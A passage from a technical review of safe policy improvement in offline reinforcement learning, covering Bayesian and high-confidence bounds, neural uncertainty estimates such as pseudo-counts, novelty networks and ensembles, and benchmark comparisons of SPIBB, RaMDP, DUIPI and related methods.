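2. For each pair, build the smallest L1 ball that satisfies the condition for every value function collected so far.
3. Solve the robust planning problem with these balls.
4. If the resulting value function also satisfies the condition, stop. Otherwise add it to the collection and return to step 2.

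The rounds may never end, in which case the learner can fall back on BCI for the remaining pairs.

A frequentist bound can use this shortcut only with a device such as Rashidinejad and colleagues' data splitting. In the Bayesian view the dataset is fixed, so the value function is fixed too, and only the environment is uncertain. As with the beta interval, the Bayesian guarantee holds only if the prior is right.

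Petrik and Russell tested the methods at a 95 per cent level on a single action with five next states, worth 1 to 5. Bounds from Hoeffding's inequality and from BCI never exceeded the true value in 200 simulated datasets, so they were wider than necessary. RSVF's did so about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. The experiment drew the true probabilities from the prior the methods assumed, so it doesn't test what happens when the prior is wrong. On RiverSwim, a small standard benchmark, even RSVF's bounds never exceeded the true value. BCI's bounds were only slightly tighter than Hoeffding's there, because the uniform prior added no information.

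All of this requires a posterior that a computer can sample from. Tables of counts provide one, but *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) calls an exact posterior over high-dimensional dynamics intractable. Neural methods therefore use ensembles instead.

### Testing a whole policy

One can also test the finished policy without estimating the uncertainty of individual state-action pairs. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) put a fifth of the episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set. The learner uses the training set to find one candidate policy, then uses the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance. It adopts the candidate only if the bound reaches a required level, normally the baseline's estimated performance. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution and keeps the baseline.

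The test needs no model and no visit counts. It multiplies each episode's return by an importance weight,

w = product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

which raises the influence of episodes that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline did. The average of the weighted returns is correct on average, provided the baseline sometimes takes every action the candidate takes. The weights can become enormous. If the candidate doubles the probability of the observed action at each of ten steps, the weight is 1,024.

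Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of computing the lower bound:

- A concentration inequality, similar to Maurer and Pontil's, caps the weighted returns at a level chosen from a small part of the data. Returns can't be negative here, so capping can only lower the estimate and the bound stays valid.
- Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed.
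- The BCa bootstrap resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times and corrects the percentiles for bias and skew.

They call the algorithm safe with the first bound and "semi-safe" with the others, which rest on a false but reasonable assumption. On 100,000 simulated samples from a skewed distribution, a 95 per cent bound from the concentration inequality never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's bound exceeded it less often than the permitted 5 per cent when the samples were small, and approached that rate as they grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5 per cent at every sample size from 20 to 2,000.

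The stricter bound needs more data. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the concentration inequality needed 900 episodes to allow an improvement. Keeping the candidate closer to the baseline, by a margin chosen through cross-validation, reduced this to 400. In an incremental version that collects new data with each accepted policy, BCa found improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6 per cent on Mountain Car with all three bounds and did not occur in the other two tasks, so the semi-safe tests had error rates well below the permitted 5 per cent.

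In the three-action example, this kind of test avoids the problem that the bootstrap has with single actions. A candidate that always plays C gives C's four successes a weight of 100 and every other record a weight of 0. The average over 500 records is 0.80, but the weighted returns are four 100s and 496 zeros, so their variance is high and the t-test's lower bound is 0.14. Resampling the weighted returns gives a similar result, about 0.2 at the 5th percentile. Each resample can contain more or fewer of C's records, so C's rarity now adds to the variance. A candidate with no successes would have zero spread, but its estimate would also be zero, so the test would reject it.

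The test also rejects good policies. The lower bound is 0.47 for always playing B and 0.56 for always playing A, even if all 500 records are used for the test. The baseline itself would fail, because its bound of 0.57 is below its true performance of 0.6035. The t-test would need about 8,500 test records for B to pass roughly half the time, while SPIBB switched to B based on 46 records of that action. Scholl and colleagues left the method out of their benchmarks because it had been uncompetitive in earlier comparisons.

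Setting aside test data limits the error probability of only a single test, because each further test adds its own chance of wrongly accepting a policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* bounded the error probability over k rounds of its incremental version by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, which at δ = 0.05 reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing.

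## Uncertainty estimates with neural networks

Most of the estimators described so far need several records of the same state-action pair, which continuous measurements and camera images rarely supply. If a helicopter's position and speed are real numbers, practically every recorded pair has a count of 1 and every other pair has a count of 0. With any threshold above 1, SPIBB would treat all pairs as uncertain and return the baseline. A neural network can estimate the value of a state that isn't in the data by generalising from similar states, but the estimate doesn't show how many records support it. The learner therefore needs a substitute for the count that also generalises across similar states.

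### Pseudo-counts

A pseudo-count adds up how similar the recorded pairs are to the pair in question. Laroche and colleagues define it for their neural version of SPIBB as

Ñ(s,a) = Σ over records i with aᵢ = a of max{0, 1 − d(s, sᵢ)}

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance between two states. A record of the same action in exactly the same state counts as 1, a record at distance 0.5 counts as one half, and a record at distance 1 or more counts as nothing.

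Their algorithm, SPIBB-DQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a state as input and has one output per action for the action's value. It trains the network towards the target

y = r + γ Σ_{uncertain a′} π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + γ [Σ_{known a′} π_b(a′|s′)] max_{known a′} Q(s′,a′)

An action is uncertain in s′ if its pseudo-count there is below N∧. If there are finitely many states and exact counts replace the pseudo-counts, these targets lead to the same action values as the tabular algorithm. When N∧ = 0, no action is uncertain, and the target is the same as in ordinary DQN.

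The 2019 test used a simulated helicopter flying over a square field one unit wide. The helicopter starts near one corner and should leave the field near the opposite one. The final reward is 1/distance − 4, where distance is measured from the target corner, and is limited to the range from −1 to 10. Leaving the field more than a third of a unit from the target corner therefore earns −1. Flying too fast also ends the episode with −1. For the baseline, the experimenters stopped training a DQN early and added some randomness to its choices. For each dataset size (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions), they generated 20 datasets and trained 15 networks on each, for a total of 300 runs per threshold.

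Ordinary DQN performed worse than the baseline on average, and its 10%-CVaR, the mean of the worst 30 runs, was the lowest possible. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean from N∧ = 1 upwards and its 10%-CVaR from N∧ = 8 upwards. RaMDP, which used the pseudo-counts to penalise rewards, stayed far below the baseline at every penalty strength tried. The 300 runs are weaker evidence for safety than they appear, because safe policy improvement is defined by a probability over datasets, and there were only 20 datasets of each size. Two unlucky datasets could account for all of the worst 30 runs.

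The formula also depends on how distance is defined. A hundred records at distance 0.9 give a pseudo-count of 10, which passes the threshold even though none of them is near the state in question. In the helicopter task this does little harm to predictions of movement, because thrust has the same effect everywhere in the field, but the final reward changes completely over such a distance. Laroche and colleagues say that they chose a task where straight-line distance makes sense. It makes much less sense for images, where moving an object by a few pixels can change more pixel values than removing a small object.

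Pseudo-counts are also slow to compute. Computing them for 10,000 transitions took about 20 minutes, and the time grows with the square of the dataset's size, so a million transitions would take about 139 days at the same speed. The finished controller also has to compare each new state with the whole dataset to determine which actions are uncertain there.

### Learned novelty

A network can learn to recognise familiar states without storing them. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced for exploration, uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each state into a list of arbitrary numbers. The other trains on the dataset to reproduce those numbers. Its remaining error is the measure of novelty:

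u(s) = ‖f_trained(s) − f_fixed(s)‖²

The error is small for states similar to those in the training data and usually large elsewhere. The same construction works for state-action pairs if the networks also receive the action as input.

This measure is better for detecting whether a state-action pair appears in the data than for estimating how often it appears. The fixed network is deterministic, so one record is enough to learn its output for that state. If the trained network can fit each of the three actions separately and trains until it does, its error is zero for C after four records, just as it is for A after 450.

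Adding noise to the targets fixes this. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) adapts a method by Kamil Ciosek and colleagues that draws a random number for every record and adds it to the target. A network that fits N records of the same state can only learn the average of their noise, whose typical size is σ/√N for noise of standard deviation σ. In this ideal case, the remaining error shrinks exactly as a count-based error does. With the paper's σ of 0.1, the error would be about 0.005 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.050 for C. Brandfonbrener and colleagues average over five pairs of networks with 64 outputs each to reduce noise in the measure itself. How closely a large network trained on images matches the ideal case has to be tested.

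In the master's thesis *Know what it does not know*, Smit (2021) tried another novelty measure, orthonormal certificates. These are extra outputs that learn to give zero on recorded data, so a value away from zero signals unfamiliar input. Smit found that these values were on an unrelated scale and had to adjust it by hand. A learner can still use them to rank state-action pairs, but it must choose a conversion factor before subtracting them from an action value.

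### Ensembles and how their members come to differ

An ensemble avoids the problem of units, because its members all estimate the quantity of interest and their disagreement is in the same units. The members must differ in some way, or they would all give the same answer. The simplest method starts each network from different random weights and trains all of them on the same data. Another gives each member its own bootstrap sample of the dataset. A third adds a frozen random network pᵢ, called a random prior, to each member's trainable part fᵢ:

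Qᵢ(s,a) = fᵢ(s,a) + w pᵢ(s,a)

Training adjusts fᵢ until the sum fits the data. Away from the data, nothing cancels the frozen part, so the members disagree. The weight w sets how much they disagree, and Smit found that it strongly affected the uncertainty estimate. He also found that estimates from Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how predictions vary when some of a network's units are switched off at random, depended strongly on the share of units switched off.

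The learner turns the disagreement into a lower bound in one of two ways:

Q_low(s,a) = mean of Qᵢ(s,a) − β × standard deviation of Qᵢ(s,a)

Q_low(s,a) = minimum of Qᵢ(s,a) over the members i

The degree of caution depends on β in the first formula and on the number of ensemble members in the second. If the members' values follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 lies 2.51 below. Adding members therefore makes the minimum more pessimistic even when the data and the spread stay the same.

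Neither formula detects an error that all members share. The average squared error of the members splits exactly into two parts:

average of (Qᵢ − Q)² = (mean of Qᵢ − Q)² + variance of Qᵢ

Disagreement among the members measures only the second part. In the three-action example, a network with a separate output for each action can fit every observed rate exactly. All members then converge to 0.600, 0.652 and 1.000, whatever their initial weights, so they don't disagree and the lower bound selects C. The average squared error for C is 0.25, all of it in the part the members share. Bootstrap samples give A and B some spread but give C none, for the reason given in the previous section. Random priors don't help either if training cancels them exactly at every recorded action.

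A penalty that pulls the trainable part toward zero would leave some of the prior in the network's output. If the penalty has the weight of one record, a fifth of the priors' spread remains at C and 1/451 at A. Without such a penalty, the networks disagree about a recorded pair because training is unfinished and because each network generalises differently between pairs. The size of the disagreement therefore depends on the architecture and training schedule as well as the number of records.

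### Shared targets

In reinforcement learning the members' training targets also contain estimated values, so the designer has to decide whose estimates to use. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compare two designs. With independent targets, each member uses only its own value of the next pair:

yᵢ = r + γ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

With shared targets, all members train towards the same pessimistic number:

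y = r + γ [mean of Qⱼ(s′, π(s′)) − standard deviation of Qⱼ(s′, π(s′))]

Shared targets were the more common design. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that these targets can raise the final estimate instead of lowering it, although applying pessimism at every step makes them look safer.

Their theorem concerns infinitely wide networks, whose training mathematicians can describe exactly. Let the matrix W hold the weight that a fitted network gives to each recorded pair when it predicts the value of each next pair. Let zᵢ be the part of member i's random initial values at the next pairs that training doesn't remove. Repeated updates carry values backward through the sum

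S = 1 + γW + γ²W² + …

After many updates, the two designs subtract the following penalties from the same average value:

independent: standard deviation of (S zᵢ) over the members

shared: S × [standard deviation of zᵢ over the members]

The independent design measures the spread after propagating each member's values, so the result can't be negative. The shared design measures the spread before multiplying it by S, which can contain negative entries when a network extrapolates. For example, a straight line through records at positions 1 and 2 predicts twice the second value minus the first at position 3, so the first record has a weight of −1.

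Suppose one pair's row of S has weights of 1 and −0.5 on two next pairs, whose spreads are 0.1 and 0.8. The shared penalty is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and subtracting it raises the estimate by 0.3. If the two errors are independent, the independent penalty is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41. With a table of values, the shared penalty can't be negative, because the weights are observed frequencies, which are never negative. Shared targets then give a penalty at least as large as independent ones do, since a weighted sum of spreads is never smaller than the spread of the weighted sum.

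Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that the reversal also occurs outside infinitely wide networks. They drew random 30-dimensional states and actions and built datasets of five episodes with five steps each. The value functions were linear, γ was 0.5, and in each next state the evaluated policy repeated the action recorded one step earlier. They excluded runs in which the updates could diverge. Of 1,000 simulations, 221 gave a bonus instead of a penalty for at least one next state-action pair. These results show that the reversal is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice, because a linear function of 60 inputs can fit 25 records in many ways and a simulation counted if just one of its 25 pairs was reversed.

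Benchmark results suggest that the choice between shared and independent targets also matters in practice. The paper's own algorithm, MSG, trains independent members and then improves the policy on the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. On mazes crossed by a simulated four-legged robot, shared targets failed completely with both four and 64 members. MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two largest mazes with 64 members, and 46.8 and 58.2 with four. The best earlier method had scored 39.6 and 47.5. On easier locomotion tasks, sharing the mean minus the standard deviation among four members did worse than using no ensemble. Sharing the minimum worked as well as MSG with four members, but with 64 it did much worse on seven of 12 datasets.

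"Pessimistic" here means below the ensemble's average, which may itself be too high. MSG's settings also show that the ensemble's spread is far from a calibrated error. On the mazes, MSG subtracted four or eight standard deviations. If the spread were the true standard error of a normally distributed estimate, subtracting four would leave the estimate above the true value only about three times in 100,000. MSG often also needed a term that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to those of recorded actions, particularly when the dataset contained little variety.

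Training 64 separate networks took about nine times as long as training one. Ensemble members that shared all but their last layer avoided most of this slowdown, but they failed on the mazes for most settings.

### Forcing the members to disagree

The minimum over the ensemble members is still an overestimate if every member overestimates the value. Gaon An and colleagues (2021) observed that the members' estimates tend to change in the same direction when an action moves away from the recorded ones. They therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises similar gradients of Qᵢ with respect to the action. More varied gradients make it more likely that at least one member assigns a low value to an unfamiliar action, so a smaller ensemble suffices. The method requires continuous actions, because it takes derivatives with respect to them.

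*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists An and colleagues' method at an average score of 76.0 on the 12 locomotion datasets of D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The scale runs from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. The best method in the comparison reaches 83.6, and one that lowers values without estimating uncertainty reaches 61.6. A high score doesn't make the spread a valid error estimate, because raising the strength of the diversity penalty, which is a setting, widens the spread even when the data are unchanged.

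Chenjia Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced pessimistic bootstrapping, which creates training targets for actions outside the dataset. On recorded transitions, each member uses its own next value minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. The learner also samples actions from its current policy and trains each member towards

Qᵢ(s,a) − β × standard deviation of Qⱼ(s,a)

This target includes no reward, because the action's reward is unknown. It lowers the action's value as long as the ensemble members disagree about that value. Bai and colleagues prove that their penalty gives a valid lower bound when the process is linear in known features, but the proof doesn't extend to the neural networks they use in practice.

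### Ensembles of dynamics models

The members can also predict the next state and reward instead of the action value. The learner then generates imagined sequences of steps, or rollouts, from the models and trains the policy on them. If μᵢ(s,a) is the average outcome that member i predicts, two common measures of disagreement are

u(s,a) = standard deviation of μᵢ(s,a) over the members

u(s,a) = largest distance between μⱼ(s,a) and μₖ(s,a) over all pairs of members

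Many such members also predict how much the outcome varies. Comparing only their predicted averages keeps this randomness out of the measure. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of games with several players, applies the second formula to predicted rewards and calls it a conservative indicator. Like the minimum, this measure grows with the size of the ensemble. For normally distributed predictions, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 5.0 with 100, so a penalty tuned for one ensemble size is wrong for another.

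Two methods from 2020 influenced how later ones use these uncertainty estimates. MOPO subtracts the uncertainty from the reward, as RaMDP does with an uncertainty computed from counts. MOReL ends a rollout with a large penalty when the models disagree too much. More recent methods stop the rollout without a penalty. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does so when the variance across five prediction heads exceeds a threshold. The heads share one recurrent network, and each learns from its own bootstrap sample.

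Ni and colleagues stop a rollout when disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of the disagreement found on the dataset itself. They use 100 models and no penalty, and their policy maximises the average return over the models. They varied one setting at a time, with these average scores on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets:

| Setting varied | Values | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 100, 20, 5 | 80.1, 71.6, 65.9 |
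| Strength of added penalty | 0, 0.2, 1, 5 | 80.1, 80.4, 73.1, 57.4 |
| Quantile at which rollouts stop | 1.0, 0.999, 0.99, 0.9 | 80.1, 69.6, 45.1, 22.5 |

The last row is counterintuitive because stopping earlier is the more cautious choice. A rollout that stops early relies on the learned action value for all later rewards, and without a penalty that value is often far too high. After H steps, the same error is weighted by only γ^H. The same uncertainty estimate can therefore reduce one error and increase another, depending on how it is used. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On one of the 12, data from a medium-quality policy for a one-legged hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset in the true environment, as is common in this field, but someone with only a single dataset can't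 do that.

### Deep-SPIBB

The methods based on ensembles so far either lower values or cut rollouts short. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the uncertainty to restrict the policy instead. Their algorithm, deep-SPIBB, takes the budget from Soft-SPIBB and replaces the counts with the noisy novelty measure described above. The measure covers states only, and the algorithm converts it into an estimate for pairs:

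u(s,a) = u(s) / √β̂(a|s)

Here β̂ is another network's estimate of the baseline policy, learned from the data. If u(s) were 1/√N(s) and β̂ were the observed frequency N(s,a)/N(s), u(s,a) would be exactly 1/√N(s,a). In Soft-SPIBB's budget ε, u(s,a) then replaces e(s,a), and β̂ replaces the known baseline. The generalised version has one budget, ε_train, for the policy whose values the network learns, and another, ε_eval, for the policy finally deployed.

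Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the mechanisms by what each method does at its most cautious setting. BCQ allows only actions whose estimated baseline probability is high enough relative to the most common action's. CQL lowers the values of unrecorded actions without an explicit uncertainty estimate. The last column applies their analysis to the three actions, and the baseline earns 0.6035 there.

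| Method | Policy at the most cautious setting | True performance with the three actions |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | always the baseline's most common action | 0.6000 |
| CQL | always the baseline's most common action | 0.6000 |
| Uncertainty penalty | the path with the least uncertainty | 0.6000 |
| Deep-SPIBB | the estimated baseline | 0.6038 |

At the opposite extreme, all four maximise the estimated values without restriction and choose C. Generalised deep-SPIBB has another extreme, at ε_train = 0, where the network learns only the baseline's values and the policy improves on them once.

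The difference matters most when the uncertainty estimate is wrong. Suppose the network mistakenly assigns zero uncertainty to C and 1/√N to the others. A penalized policy then chooses C at every penalty strength, because C has the highest estimate and nothing is deducted from it. Deep-SPIBB also shifts probability to C, but a small budget limits the damage. At ε = 0.001 it moves 0.021 of the probability from A to C and loses 0.002. At ε = 0.1 it always plays C. The protection therefore depends on choosing a small budget, which requires knowing that the estimate is poor.

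In the 2022 experiments, the generalised version outperformed the penalty on all ten datasets from two simple tasks, balancing a pole and catching a falling object. The penalty did especially badly on the catching task, which used images and smaller datasets. On Atari video games, with 1 per cent of a standard dataset, deep-SPIBB scored two to four times as high as a copy of the baseline and about the same as CQL. The penalty never reached the copy's score. All methods used the same uncertainty estimates, and the experimenters tried four settings for each and reported the best.

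Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran a check that casts doubt on how much their uncertainty estimate contributed. On the Atari game Seaquest, they replaced u(s,a) with 1/√β̂(a|s), which ignores how familiar the state is. This still beat a novelty network that received the state and action together. They conclude that state novelty either matters little in this game or is estimated too poorly to add much. They also state that their estimates don't support the guarantees of the tabular case.

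### Does disagreement track the true error?

None of the neural estimates described so far has a proven finite-sample guarantee. The theorem in *Why So Pessimistic?* describes what an ensemble computes, but not how often the true value lies above the result. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether disagreement is a usable error estimate, and several studies from 2026 measured this directly. All of them test world models, which are networks that compress each camera image into a shorter list of numbers and use these to predict the future.

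*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured the rank correlation between the disagreement of five models and their actual prediction errors. A correlation of 1 means that disagreement ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means that it is uninformative. The correlation was 0.678 for actions from a policy suited to the task and 0.027 for random actions, which is too close to zero to establish any relationship. The study measured errors in the compressed representation, which may differ from errors about the physical world.

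Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, compared the disagreement among three models with their physical errors in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The models, trained on recorded episodes, predicted where the block would go, and a separate network estimated the block's position from each prediction so that the error could be measured in pixels. One step ahead, on familiar data, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56. In imagined rollouts, where penalties and stopping rules apply, the correlation had dropped to 0.22 by step 15. When they pooled the predictions from all steps, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

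They then changed the conditions and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change:

| Change | Physical error multiplied by | Disagreement multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar actions, tenth imagined step | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Slippery floor, one step ahead | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction, one step ahead | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | unchanged | 1.13 |

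The first row matters most for batch learning, because a new policy is useful only if it acts differently from the old one. The error more than doubled, but a penalty proportional to disagreement would have grown by only a fifth. By step 50, disagreement was lower for the unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones. The other rows are outside the usual definition of safe policy improvement, which assumes that the environment hasn't changed since the data were collected.

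However, the slippery floor shows why disagreement can fail. When Khan and Šiljak removed all evidence of the block's motion from the models' input, the prediction error changed by a few per cent at most. The models had learned to ignore that motion, so none could detect that the block was sliding, and they all made the same wrong prediction. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, since its members would ignore the same evidence. Their ensemble was weak, with three members trained for about 5 per cent as many steps as the published model, but the published model ignored the motion too.

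Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a different failure in Dreamer, a widely used family of world models. They started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states and ran the same actions in the simulator. Disagreement among five predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined rollouts drifted back to familiar states, whether or not the real robot would have gone there. The predicted rewards were systematically too high, apparently because the familiar states were also the successful ones. Khan and Šiljak didn't see this drift, and disagreement in their rollouts kept rising, so the effect may depend on the architecture. Berger and colleagues also tested models that work with measured positions and speeds. Their rollouts became unstable, but disagreement was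 a better guide to the error because the two rose together.

Even where disagreement ranks errors correctly, a given level of disagreement does not correspond to a fixed size of error. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation* uses the same rule to set a separate threshold for each robot, which gives 0.081 for the four-legged ANYmal-D and 0.133 for a simulated ant. *UNIQ* (2026) also notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, and it corrects for this with conformal calibration. Conformal methods compare disagreement with actual errors on held-out records and choose a margin wide enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of them.

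Standard conformal methods have a finite-sample guarantee, but it is an average over all pairs and applies to new records drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. It does not extend to a new policy, which draws its actions differently. In the three-action example, C makes up 0.8 per cent of the data, so a margin could fail on every record of C and still cover 95 per cent of all records. If the learner set aside 50 of the 500 records for calibration, they would contain 0.4 records of C on average, and usually none.

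## Measured effects of the estimator on the safety of the new policy

In experiments on fully known environments, the method with the best average performance was often not the safest. The ranking of the methods also changed with the quality of the baseline policy and the amount of data.

### Penalty strength and count threshold on a small grid

In 2019 Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, from 10 to 10,000 trajectories, on their grid of 25 states. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner. Each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.75, to each side with probability 0.10, and backwards with probability 0.05. The baseline policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. At γ = 0.95, these are the values of a guaranteed reward of 1 about 18 and 10 steps away.

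RaMDP and Π≤b-SPIBB performed best on average, and Πb-SPIBB was close behind. RaMDP subtracts κ/√N from each reward, and it did well only at κ = 0.003. It behaved like the naive learner at 0.002 and below, and stayed away from the goal at 0.004 and above, as robust planning did. Even at 0.003, its worst 1 per cent of runs averaged below the baseline on small datasets.

The printed formula doesn't explain such a narrow window. At κ = 0.004, the penalties on recorded pairs can lower a policy's value by at most 0.004/(1−0.95) = 0.08, too little to outweigh a goal worth up to 0.6. Scholl and colleagues later settled on κ = 0.05 for random problems that also give a reward of 1 at the goal. The programs may scale the penalty differently from the formula.

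SPIBB was much less sensitive to its setting. Its policies were safe at almost every count threshold that Laroche and colleagues tried, with one slight exception for Πb-SPIBB at a low threshold with only ten trajectories. At N∧ = 20 both versions were safe and still came close to the best policy on large datasets. Too high a threshold only delays improvement, because the learner keeps copying the baseline, whereas too strong a penalty can produce a policy worse than the baseline, because the agent favours well-recorded states whether or not they lead to a reward.

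The two other competitors did poorly for different reasons. Thomas and colleagues' test, which accepts a finished policy only if a lower bound on its performance is high enough, worked best at δ = 0.9, where the bound is meant to hold with a probability of only 10 per cent. The method was then nearly safe, but it fell well short of the best policy on large datasets. The choice of δ hardly affected robust planning. With its safety test, robust planning returned the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Without the test, it did worse than the naive learner both on average and in the worst runs.

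### How good the baseline already is

Laroche and colleagues also varied the baseline. They generated random problems with four actions per state, where each action can lead to four next states and only the state that is hardest to reach pays a reward. (The paper gives the number of states as 50 in one place and 25 in another.) A parameter η places the baseline between a uniformly random policy and the best one:

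ρ(π_b) = η ρ(best) + (1−η) ρ(random)

With a poor baseline (η = 0.1), almost any use of the data is an improvement. The naive learner and RaMDP performed best both on average and in their worst runs, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets but caught up on larger ones. With a good baseline (η = 0.9), few changes help and many do harm. Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest average, followed by RaMDP and Πb-SPIBB, with the naive learner close behind, but only the two SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

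Across all nine values of η, RaMDP was unsafe in a large region, mainly where the baseline was good or the dataset was small. Π≤b-SPIBB was safe throughout, but became slightly unsafe at η = 0.9 when the experimenters lowered its threshold too far.

The scores in this test exaggerate losses against good baselines because they are scaled by the distance between the baseline's performance, scored 0, and the best possible performance, scored 1. At η = 0.9, that distance is a tenth of the gap between the random policy and the best one, so a score of −0.5 is a loss of 5 per cent of the gap. The same loss at η = 0.1 would give a score of −0.06. Laroche and colleagues therefore call −0.5 a good performance at η = 0.9. An owner who tolerates a fixed loss ζ should convert the scores back to performance losses before comparing methods.

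### Value penalties against policy restrictions

In 2022, Scholl and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 10,000 trials on each of two benchmarks. They tuned every method separately for each benchmark, so the results show how well the methods can perform with good settings found in the true environment.

The first benchmark used random problems with 50 states and η = 0.9. RaMDP and DUIPI, the method that passes variances through the Bellman equation, had the best average performance on datasets of at least 20 trajectories. The naive learner and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB came next, ahead of the other soft methods, and the two original SPIBB algorithms came last. R-MIN did badly on very small datasets but caught up on larger ones. Several cautious methods beat the naive learner on average, which shows that accounting for uncertainty can help even someone who doesn't care about the worst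 runs.

The methods ranked differently in the worst 1 per cent of runs. The naive learner was last overall, and RaMDP and R-MIN did very poorly with few trajectories. The SPIBB family did well even with few trajectories, and Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB was the best of them. DUIPI did very poorly below 100 trajectories but beat every other method above that.

The original SPIBB algorithms thus had the lowest averages here, although they had been among the best in Laroche and colleagues' test with equally good baselines. A change in the benchmark may account for part of this. The experimenters build the baseline from the best policy, which wouldn't be known in a real application, so Scholl and colleagues turned one more state into a rewarding goal afterwards. Because the baseline doesn't account for this goal, a learner can gain more by departing from the baseline, which favours less cautious methods.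 The two tests also used different values of κ for RaMDP.

The second benchmark was Wet Chicken, in which a boat moves on a river with a waterfall. Rewards rise towards the waterfall, but a boat that goes over it starts again at the far end of the river. The baseline steers for the middle of the river and paddles back once it is there, choosing one action in ten at random. It scores 29.8, compared with 20.7 for a uniformly random policy and 43.1 for the best policy. RaMDP again had the highest average, followed by the SPIBB family. In the worst 1 per cent of runs, the three soft methods did best, with Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB first, and the naive learner's score was too low to appear on the chart.

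DUIPI was the exception on this benchmark, where it and the naive learner had the worst averages. Scholl and colleagues suspect that it can't estimate the variance well in such an environment. Its tuned setting, ξ = 0.5, was also barely cautious. Even if all DUIPI's assumptions hold, the true value should exceed its lowered estimate with a probability of only 69 per cent. On the random problems the tuned ξ was 0.1, which corresponds to 54 per cent.

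### One algorithm with two error functions

Most of these comparisons change the estimator and the algorithm together. Scholl and colleagues also ran one algorithm with two estimators, which isolates the estimator's effect. The algorithm was Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the repaired soft method with a valid safety proof. Its error function came either from Hoeffding's inequality or from Maurer and Pontil's bound, which uses the observed variance of the returns. The choice had made no significant difference in the tuned tests. For this comparison, they chose settings on Wet Chicken that made the guarantee informative, with δ = 0.01 and a budget of ε = 0.01, so the largest permitted loss is εG_max/(1−γ) = 0.01 × 40/0.05 = 8.

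This experiment also included DUIPI, with ξ set for 99 per cent confidence. The baseline now chose one action in five at random and scored 29.5. The table gives the 1%-CVaR, which is the average of the worst 100 of 10,000 runs. Both soft versions had a guaranteed level of 21.5 at every dataset size.

| Steps in the dataset | Soft method, Hoeffding | Soft method, Maurer–Pontil | DUIPI | DUIPI's guaranteed level |
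|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

After a million steps, the Hoeffding version's worst runs were 2.6 points above the baseline and the Maurer–Pontil version's were 5.9 points above it, with the same guarantee. The best policy is 13.6 points above the baseline, so using Maurer–Pontil raised the share of the possible improvement achieved in the worst runs from 19 to 43 per cent.

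The gain depends on how much probability the learner can move within the budget. In a million steps, an average state on this river is visited 40,000 times, with the baseline's preferred action taken 33,600 times and each of the others 1,600 times. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the errors for the preferred action and a rare one add up to 0.137, so the learner may move only 7 per cent of the probability from the first to the second. If the returns had a standard deviation of a tenth of their range, it could move 16 per cent under Maurer and Pontil's bound. With 5,000 steps, it can move only about half a per cent under Hoeffding's inequality, which is why the policies in the first row barely differ from the baseline.

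The budget ε affects the 1%-CVaR far more than the confidence parameter δ does. Halving ε raised the guaranteed level to 25.5, but after a million steps it lowered the 1%-CVaR from 32.1 to 30.9 with Hoeffding's inequality and from 35.4 to 33.2 with Maurer and Pontil's bound. Dividing δ by ten lowered it by only 0.2 and 0.5 points respectively, because δ appears inside a logarithm and the Hoeffding errors grow by just 11 per cent.

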